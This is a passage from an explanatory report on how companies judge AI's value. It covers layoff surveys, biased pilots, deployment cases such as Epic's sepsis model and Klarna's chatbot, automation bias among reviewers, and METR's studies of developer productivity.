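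There are other reasons to be cautious about the report. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* notes that Scaled Agile, which sells AI training, sponsored the report, and one of the report's main findings is that training pays off. Executives were also explaining their own decisions, and preparing for AI is a more flattering explanation than falling sales. The magazine Chief Executive reports that AI is already driving staff reductions at nearly a third of companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure unless most of those reductions are small.

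Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answers. Mercer, a consultancy, surveyed 825 senior executives and 1,650 heads of human resources for a 2026 report. *CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 99% expected at least some AI-driven layoffs at their companies within two years. Fortune's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026) reports that 44% of firms in a survey of US finance chiefs planned some AI-related cuts in 2026. That survey drew on 603 responses from a regular panel and 145 from other groups (Atlanta Fed, 2026), and the planned cuts came to only about 0.4% of jobs. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that just 9% of chief executives of large US companies told KPMG they planned AI-related cuts that year. A company with 10,000 staff that expects to lose two clerks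 could honestly answer yes to Mercer and no to KPMG.

#### Other reasons for the cuts

Employers may be blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. S&P Global found that 994 of the 1,200 large listed companies in its global index had fewer staff in January 2026 than a year earlier, far more than could plausibly have replaced people with AI. By October, employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI, but Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labor data gives reason to doubt those attributions. Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI, which is different from expecting AI to do those jobs. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Gartner research suggesting that this is common.

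Another Gartner study, of 350 executives, provides better evidence that companies often cut staff before AI produces results. Fortune (2026) reported in May that 80% of those who had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was generating returns. If companies were waiting for results, those with good returns should have cut more.

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study Anthropic published in November 2026, based on 66 interviews at 58 of its US business customers, which it chose for variety and not as a representative sample. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026). One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire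 by more than 90%, but only after it had deployed an agent to check documents, so it was responding to a working system. Anthropic's customers may be better than most companies at using AI, though.

Leaving a post empty in anticipation of better AI can be reasonable. A company that hires a trainee today expects to employ her for years, and AI will probably be able to do much more of her job within that time. Leaving a post empty is also fairly easy to reverse, whereas dismissing an experienced team is harder to undo because the company loses the people who knew how to do the work and could have spotted the system's mistakes.

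#### What they expected and what happened

Two studies compare companies' confidence in AI with their results. Baslandze, Edwards and Graham, who analyzed the survey of finance chiefs, found that firms perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their figures showed. They think this is probably because revenue takes time to catch up, in which case the executives may turn out to be right. A study of company finances and millions of employee reviews, described by one of its researchers in Fortune (August 2026), found that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link with productivity, whereas employees' feelings about AI were among the strongest predictors of it. This doesn't prove that enthusiasm among staff causes the gains, because people at thriving companies may feel better about everything.

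McKinsey's yearly survey comes closest to comparing forecasts with outcomes. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents weren't necessarily the same people, and a company that used AI to produce more with the same staff would count as a failed forecast even if the technology had worked perfectly. Expectations still rose after the missed forecast, and 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. This forecast may be more accurate because models have improved so much since 2025.

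## What pilots and early rollouts have shown

A pilot is an organization's first real chance to check such forecasts against its own work. But it can have the same faults as a demonstration, because the people who want the system usually decide where and how to try it.

Suppose an insurer tries an AI claims system for six weeks in one of its 100 offices. It picks the office with the tidiest records, where the manager asked to take part. Two of the vendor's engineers sit with the 20 staff and fix problems the same day. The insurer would need 200 engineers to give all 2,000 of its staff the same support, so the pilot tests the system with help that a full rollout won't have. Six weeks is also too short to reliably reveal rare problems. If a flood of storm claims arrives about once every six months on average, the pilot has a 79% chance of missing it.

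A short pilot can also make a system look worse than it is, because staff are still learning to use it and some connections to other software don't work yet. An insurer that gives up after six weeks may reject a system that would have paid for itself within a year.

### Ten good pilots that predicted too much

The best measurement of this problem comes from outside AI, in trials of a household energy program. The American company Opower mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbors' and gave tips on saving. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analyzed 111 randomized trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

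In the first ten trials, households cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. These trials included 508,000 households in different parts of the country, which made them much better than the pilots most companies run. Even so, the average saving in the 101 later trials was only 1.26%.

Allcott also tried to predict the later results from the early ones, correcting for known differences between households, such as house size and heating. His two methods overestimated the later savings by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or between a third and a half. The larger error came from a correction that made the prediction less accurate. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, which should have made the reports more effective there, but something he couldn't observe more than canceled this out.

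Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the reports sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity. For-profit utilities tended to join later and get weaker results. Starting with the most responsive customers is cost-effective, as Allcott points out, but it makes the early results a poor forecast of the later ones.

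The smallest trial overstated the savings the most. Before Opower's program, researchers had hung similar energy-use comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects were three to six times larger than in Opower's first ten trials. But the reports did work, as all these studies found, and even the worst of the 111 sites saved an estimated 0.5%.

Allcott also describes a more serious example from medicine. In the 1990s two large trials found that an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Death rates turned out to be significantly higher at other hospitals, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

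An AI vendor's first customers are probably also unusually keen and well prepared, though nobody seems to have tested this by running a hundred randomized trials of the same AI product. Unlike a letter about electricity, AI products improve between the pilot and the rollout, which could offset much or all of the bias.

### Five AI systems in use

In five well-known cases, people have described in some detail both the early evidence for an AI system and what happened when it went into use. No public record shows that a demonstration caused any of the decisions to use these systems. We can at most infer that one did, and in some cases another explanation is more likely.

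| Case | What supporters could show | What they had measured before the decision | What use revealed | Was a demonstration the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's eye screening in Thailand | Specialist-level accuracy | Results on 25,326 readable images | The system rejected 21% of clinics' photographs | No evidence; published tests are a likelier cause |
| Epic's sepsis model | Epic's own accuracy figures | Epic's results on 405,000 patient encounters | At one hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases | No evidence; it came with software hospitals already had |
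| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | A claimed drop of 2,000 calls a week | Call volumes over a short period | Calls were rising | No evidence |
| Klarna's chat assistant | A month of excellent results | Speed, satisfaction and repeat inquiries | Lower quality, according to the chief executive | Only inferred, from his early enthusiasm for OpenAI |
| McDonald's voice ordering | About 85% of orders correct | The same figure, at ten restaurants | Accuracy was still too low after a larger test | No evidence; McDonald's never rolled it out nationally |

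#### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Google developed a system that looks for the damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program. The system caught about 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the program's human graders caught just under three-quarters, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

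All of those images were "gradable", or clear enough to assess. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics where the system received whatever images the camera produced. In the first six months the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that could be made properly dark. Some of the rejected images looked readable to the nurses.

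Suppose the system would also reject 21% of the images that show serious damage. It would then detect 77% of these cases itself (0.79 × 0.97), although its accuracy on gradable images hadn't changed. Whether the rest were found would depend on what the clinic did next. Under the original rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the trouble this might cause. One clinic also lost its internet connection for two hours and screened only 100 of the 200 patients it had expected.

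Google's team had gone to the clinics to find such problems, and it changed the rules so that specialists would review ungradable images before anyone had to travel. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the work as one of the first published studies of its kind.

The system's accuracy held up well in a trial of 7,651 patients that ran in the Thai program until March 2020. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked its work caught 85%. The trial overlapped with the nurses' troubles, so the system was frustrating to use even while it was very accurate. By 2024 Google had licensed the technology to companies in Thailand and India, which planned six million free screenings over ten years.

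#### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that estimates the risk of sepsis from a patient's record and can alert staff. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and it became one of the most widely used sepsis warning systems in American hospitals.

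In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At a typical alert setting, the sepsis model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged. Only 183 of them hadn't received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 hospitalizations flagged.

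One of the Michigan researchers nevertheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had used billing codes to determine who had sepsis and when, which the Michigan team thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The news site STAT also reported that the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A model can score well by using orders for sepsis treatment, but a doctor who has already ordered treatment doesn't need an alert. In a later Michigan study, the score fell to about 0.5 when researchers counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis.

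Michigan's results don't settle how well the Epic sepsis model works elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, which are probably the hospitals that most want a good warning system.

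A mediocre model can still help if a hospital has the right routine for using it. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, researchers showed doctors and pharmacists the model's alerts for a randomly chosen group of emergency patients and hid them for the rest. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, making it depend less on doctors' orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it.

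Hospitals probably didn't need a demonstration to persuade them to adopt the model. It was available inside software they already used, and STAT reported that Epic had offered financial rewards for adopting tools like it.

#### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer the phones (Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*). The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

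In August the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the jobs were needed and that it had apologized. The union had an incentive to make the bank look bad, but Lee writes in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that, according to the Australian Financial Review, the bank itself conceded that calls had risen.

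Both claims about the calls could be true. If weekly calls would have risen by 10,000 without the bot but rose by 8,000 with it, the bot saved 2,000 calls a week even though the staff got busier. The bank could have separated the bot's effect from the rise that would have happened anyway by giving the bot to a random half of callers, but there is no sign that it did.

The 2,000 calls were also a tiny share of the total. The bank's contact center takes about 50,000 calls a day, according to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026). That is about 350,000 a week, so the claimed saving was roughly 0.6%. Ordinary fluctuations in call volume could easily hide a change that small. And if 45 people had been handling those 2,000 calls a week, each was taking only about nine per working day. The bank may have had other savings in mind, but it hasn't published them.

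It was too early to conclude from the reversal that AI can't do this work. By July 2026, a new system the bank built with Microsoft was handling more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. Bank staff tested the tools on banking problems for several weeks before putting them into use, and the system transfers customers to a person if they seem vulnerable. Tarre reports that in May 2026 it resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations without the customer leaving that channel. This is the bank's own figure, it doesn't cover phone calls, and its meaning depends on how the bank counts customers who gave up. Even so, the result is much better than most people would have expected after the events of August 2025.

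ITPro advised other companies to try AI but wait a few months before making anyone redundant, although a few weeks would have been enough at Commonwealth Bank.

#### Klarna's famous month

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, put an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models into its customer service in early 2024. It reported a month later, on 27 February (The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*), that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI repeats these figures on its site, along with a 25% drop in repeat inquiries and a fall from 11 minutes to under two in the time customers needed to resolve an issue.

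This was live use on a huge scale, which made it much better evidence than a demonstration. But the figures had the same effect on everyone else as a demonstration would. Shares in Teleperformance, a large call center company, fell sharply on the news.

Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, but the assistant probably got easier questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 95% of customers with simple questions and 65% of those with hard ones, and two-thirds of questions are simple. Their average is 85%. If an assistant then takes over all the simple questions and satisfies 85% of those customers, it matches the human agents' earlier average, even though it does 10 points worse than they did on the same questions. Klarna hasn't published the figures that would show whether this happened.

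In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", that the result was "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. According to the interview, which The Star ran as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Klarna was trying out a new kind of remote agent and had only two so far. It hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through other companies, so much of the plan was to replace some human agents with others.

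Siemiatkowski soon clarified that Klarna wasn't retreating from AI (March (2025), *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). By November he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive (2025)). But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and that customers had complained of generic answers.

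CX Dive also notes that Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million over the year, but Klarna had 32% more active users, so its spending per user fell by about 10%. Klarna later reported that its revenue had grown 104% since late 2022 while its headcount had fallen 49%. Its growth hasn't obviously suffered, and the lower quality Siemiatkowski described may have been worth accepting.

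Early impressions of the technology may have mattered here, since Siemiatkowski said in 2023 that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", but this is an inference from one remark. He was also under heavy pressure to cut costs, because investors had reduced Klarna's valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022.

#### Ordering at the drive-through

McDonald's bought Apprente, a startup that made voice-ordering software, in 2019, and by June 2021 it was testing automated ordering at ten restaurants in Chicago. McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that the system got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to take over about a fifth of them. He also warned investors that it was a big leap from ten restaurants to 14,000, with their different menus, promotions and accents.

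An accuracy of 85% isn't as bad as it sounds. Mystery shoppers for an annual industry study found that American drive-throughs got only about 85% of orders right that year with people taking them. That figure includes mistakes in the kitchen, though, while Kempczinski's presumably covers only order-taking.

IBM took over McDonald's voice-ordering technology in late 2021, and the test grew to more than 100 restaurants. In 2022 an analyst at the investment bank BTIG put the system's accuracy in the low 80% range, well short of the about 95% that McDonald's wanted. Customers posted videos of the system adding bacon to ice cream and ordering hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets. In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end the test the following month but still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

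McDonald's made the best use of a pilot among these five cases, because it found out that the system wasn't good enough while fewer than 1% of its American restaurants were using it. The press still treated the pilot as an embarrassment.

Other chains have had mixed results with AI voice ordering. Taco Bell, which had it at more than 500 restaurants, told the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that it was reconsidering where to use it, because employees might take orders better at busy times. In February 2026, Burger King was still testing the technology at fewer than 100 restaurants, and one of its executives called it a risky bet.

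The extra support in a pilot can also be invisible. Presto Automation sold voice ordering to chains such as Checkers and Carl's Jr. In 2023 it disclosed that workers in places like the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. A restaurant manager could have watched the system take orders smoothly for a month and learned very little about how well the software worked without human help.

### Do 95% of pilots fail?

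Five cases that reporters found interesting can't show how often AI projects go wrong. The most quoted failure rate, 95% of generative AI pilots, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects.

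The report found that 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into production. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The 95% figure includes organizations that never ran a pilot, so it is not the failure rate of pilots.

The same report could also have supported an optimistic headline, because general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better. Half of the organizations had piloted one and 40% had successfully implemented one, a success rate of 80%.

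A task-specific tool counted as a success only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might count as a failure. But the evidence for that effect was the judgment of users and executives rather than financial accounts. The sample was also small and wasn't random. If the 5% comes from the interviews, it represents two or three organizations, and even if the interview sample had been random, the result would be consistent with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 16%.

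Futuriom, a technology research firm, published a piece explaining why it didn't believe the study. The researchers also had an interest in the result, because their project works on the kind of AI systems they argued companies need, ones that learn and connect with one another. Many companies probably did get little from custom AI tools in early 2025, but the 95% figure is a poor measure of how many.

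#### Other failure rates

Another popular figure comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, which says that by some estimates more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND didn't measure this rate itself, but interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They most often blamed leaders for misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem AI was supposed to solve. They may well be right, though engineers would be expected to blame management, and RAND acknowledges this weakness.

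Newer surveys give very different answers because they ask different questions. Fortune (2025) cites an IBM survey in which only about one AI project in four had delivered the return it promised. S&P Global Market Intelligence, the Wharton School and the consultancy PwC have also published figures:

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025 | 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier |
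| IBM, 2025 | About 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return |
| Wharton, 2025 | About 74% of business leaders reported a positive return on generative AI |
| PwC, January 2026 | 56% of chief executives reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI |

These results can all be true at once. A company might abandon six of its ten projects, make a modest profit on the other four, and see no change in its total revenue or costs.

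IBM's figure comes closest to measuring overconfidence, because it compares results with expectations. If forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, about half of projects would meet expectations. But returns on new technology are often very uneven. Suppose a company expects $1 million from each of ten projects, and one earns $10 million while the others earn nothing. Nine of the ten fell short, yet the company's total forecast was exactly right. IBM's result therefore suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. We would also need to know how much the successful quarter of projects earned.

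#### When stopping is the right decision

Headlines about failed pilots rest on the assumption that a pilot should lead to deployment. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of working at a company. Deploying it would gain the company $3 million if it works and lose $2 million if it doesn't. Deploying straight away would therefore lose $500,000 on average (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2, in millions), so the company would do better not to deploy the system at all.

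Now suppose a $200,000 pilot will reliably show whether the system works. The company deploys the system 30% of the time, for an average gain of $700,000 per pilot (0.3 × 3 − 0.2, in millions). Every such pilot is therefore worth running, even though the company will abandon 70% of them.

If the company runs the pilot at its best office with the vendor's engineers on hand, half of the bad systems might pass. Its average gain is then zero (0.3 × 3 − 0.35 × 2 − 0.2), the same as if it had never run a pilot, even though it abandons only 35% of its pilots and a survey would record a failure rate half as high.

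## Why using the system does not quickly correct the first impression

If a flawed system gets through a weak pilot, its daily users have the next chance to notice the flaws. They see thousands of its outputs, while the executives who approved it may have seen only a demonstration. But users can learn how often the system is wrong only if they check its work or find out later what happened, and many do neither.

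People's initial expectations also affect how they use a system. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when the trust was unwarranted. A vendor might therefore restore a customer's confidence by plausibly explaining each mistake, without improving the product.

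### Omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. Complacency, a closely related problem, is monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an insurer's fraud detector misses a fake claim and the clerk pays it. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, as when the detector flags an honest claim and the clerk refuses it without reading the file.

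In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how students used an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. When the aid failed to report an event, students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed that it was a mistake.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Everyone at a demonstration is watching the output, but in daily use, a clerk with sixty claims to finish by five o'clock has good reason to look at something else. The review also found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor training reliably fixes it.

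### Ten right answers, then twelve wrong ones

One of the clearest measurements of automation bias among professionals comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They also saw ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

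| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten mammograms worked much like a successful demonstration. The radiologists had good reason to think well of the system after that, since a system that is wrong 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.7^10). But they could still see every image and could have judged each one for themselves.

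The radiologists also rejected some good advice, giving wrong ratings to about a fifth of the mammograms that the AI rated correctly. If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 62% of them right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Accepting every AI rating would have scored 70%, so the two less experienced groups did worse than the AI alone.

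These figures aren't estimates of what happens in hospitals, because the AI system was simulated and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any advice.

Experience gave better protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so three unusually careful experts could explain the last result.

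AI advice sometimes leads people to re-examine a case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their minds. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they had become surer without necessarily seeing anything new in the image.

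### How a reviewer can hide errors

Many organizations respond to worries about an AI system by promising that a person will check its output. This works only if the person keeps finding the errors, and the organization may not be able to tell from its own figures whether that is happening.

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200. In the first month the reviewers are careful and catch 160. By the sixth month they are skimming and catch 40. The insurer counts the errors they find:

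recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors caught

The system hasn't changed, but its recorded error rate falls from 1.6% to 0.4% because reviewers miss more of its errors and each missed error counts as a success. The system seems four times as good as it was, while the number of wrong decisions that reach customers rises from 40 to 160 a month. A manager who trusts the recorded rate may cut the number of reviewers, and the rate will then fall again.

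Attention is hard to maintain when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as a system improves. If each check takes two minutes and 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error finds one every 100 minutes on average. If 0.1% are wrong, finding one takes more than 33 hours. Reviewers who check less may therefore be acting sensibly, at least where errors are easy to fix. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that more reliable AI can make it harder for a firm to motivate people to stay vigilant.

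Qi and Wang's own mathematical model shows how a better system can produce worse results. Workers in the model divide limited effort among projects, and the more capable they believe the AI to be, the less effort they put into each one. If they judge it accurately, better AI always improves the joint result. If they overrate it, there can be a range in which they withdraw effort faster than the AI improves. Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers:

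| System's error rate | Share of errors the reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% |

Halving the system's error rate leaves customers worse off here, because the reviewers relax too soon. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewers are barely useful, but customers are better off than at the start. In Qi and Wang's model, better AI still helps when workers underrate it, but more slowly. This result is theoretical, and nobody has shown how often real firms fall into the range where improving the AI makes outcomes worse.

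### Accepting bad advice and refusing good advice

Counting how often people accept AI advice doesn't show whether they use it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Of the 22 studies it found that measured reliance this way, 20 used novices, so most of this research provides little evidence about experienced professionals.

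In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation of it. Although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, their accuracy rose only from 37% to 50% when they saw its answers. Most would probably have done better to accept every answer. The explanations made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy further.

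Explanations were much more useful in another of the experiments, which used reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered them, and the researchers picked questions so that 60% of its answers were right.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
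| AI answer and its explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they rejected so many correct answers. People who also saw its explanations did better than the AI alone. They could probably follow a written argument well enough to notice a flaw, which is harder when the explanation describes a visual pattern in words. Even so, they left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. A company that adds explanations to its AI system would need to test whether they help its staff find errors or just reassure them.

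### Feeling faster

Organizations often ask staff whether an AI tool saves them time. In early 2025, METR tested whether people can tell if it does. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

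Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%, but the work had taken 19% longer. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

The tasks the programmers expected to take longest usually did, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody fixes the same bug both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare each result with. Keeping records wouldn't have helped any one of them much, because each did only about 15 tasks, which took two hours on average. If the times varied with a standard deviation of two hours, chance alone would typically make a programmer's average times with and without AI differ by about an hour, more than twice the 23-minute effect they needed to detect.

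The result may not apply to other programming work. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old and large, averaging more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on newer or less familiar software. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount.

#### A year later

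METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part, and AI now reduced their time by an estimated 18%, with a 95% range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined said they held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from joining.

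The programmers' belief that AI saved them 20% was badly wrong in the spring of 2025, but it would have been close to the best estimate from the later experiment, because the tools had improved. An organization that banned AI coding tools for its staff after reading the first result would soon have been underestimating them.

People now report much bigger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People can quickly finish a task that was hardly worth doing, such as building an attractive dashboard that nobody needs.

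METR gives reasons to doubt these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment and corrected for it, possibly too much.

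#### The efficiency-gain illusion

The same gap between felt and measured savings appears on very simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people doing things like adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. People predicted a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to rule out chance.

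Participants predicted quite accurately how long they would take on their own (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected to take 43 seconds with AI and took 86. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a prompt and read the reply. The easiest tasks took ten seconds longer with the chatbot than without it.

Using AI did make the tasks feel easier, although by less than people predicted, and some of METR's programmers also said that working with AI took less effort. This may partly explain why people think AI speeds up their work even when it doesn't. Someone who finishes the day less tired could easily believe that the work went faster, and being less tired is a real benefit even if the work took just as long.

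Brief experience with the chatbot made the mistake worse. In a third experiment, people who had to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two tasks alone. The chatbot users were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster without AI. But the experiment lasted a single session, and people might learn over several weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and every task took less than five minutes, so the study did not measure savings on a long report or a large program.

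### More code, and fewer people reading it

A company can avoid relying on its employees' impressions by counting what they produce, but this has its own problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests (proposed changes to the code), which rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate attributes a 46% increase to the developers' use of AI.

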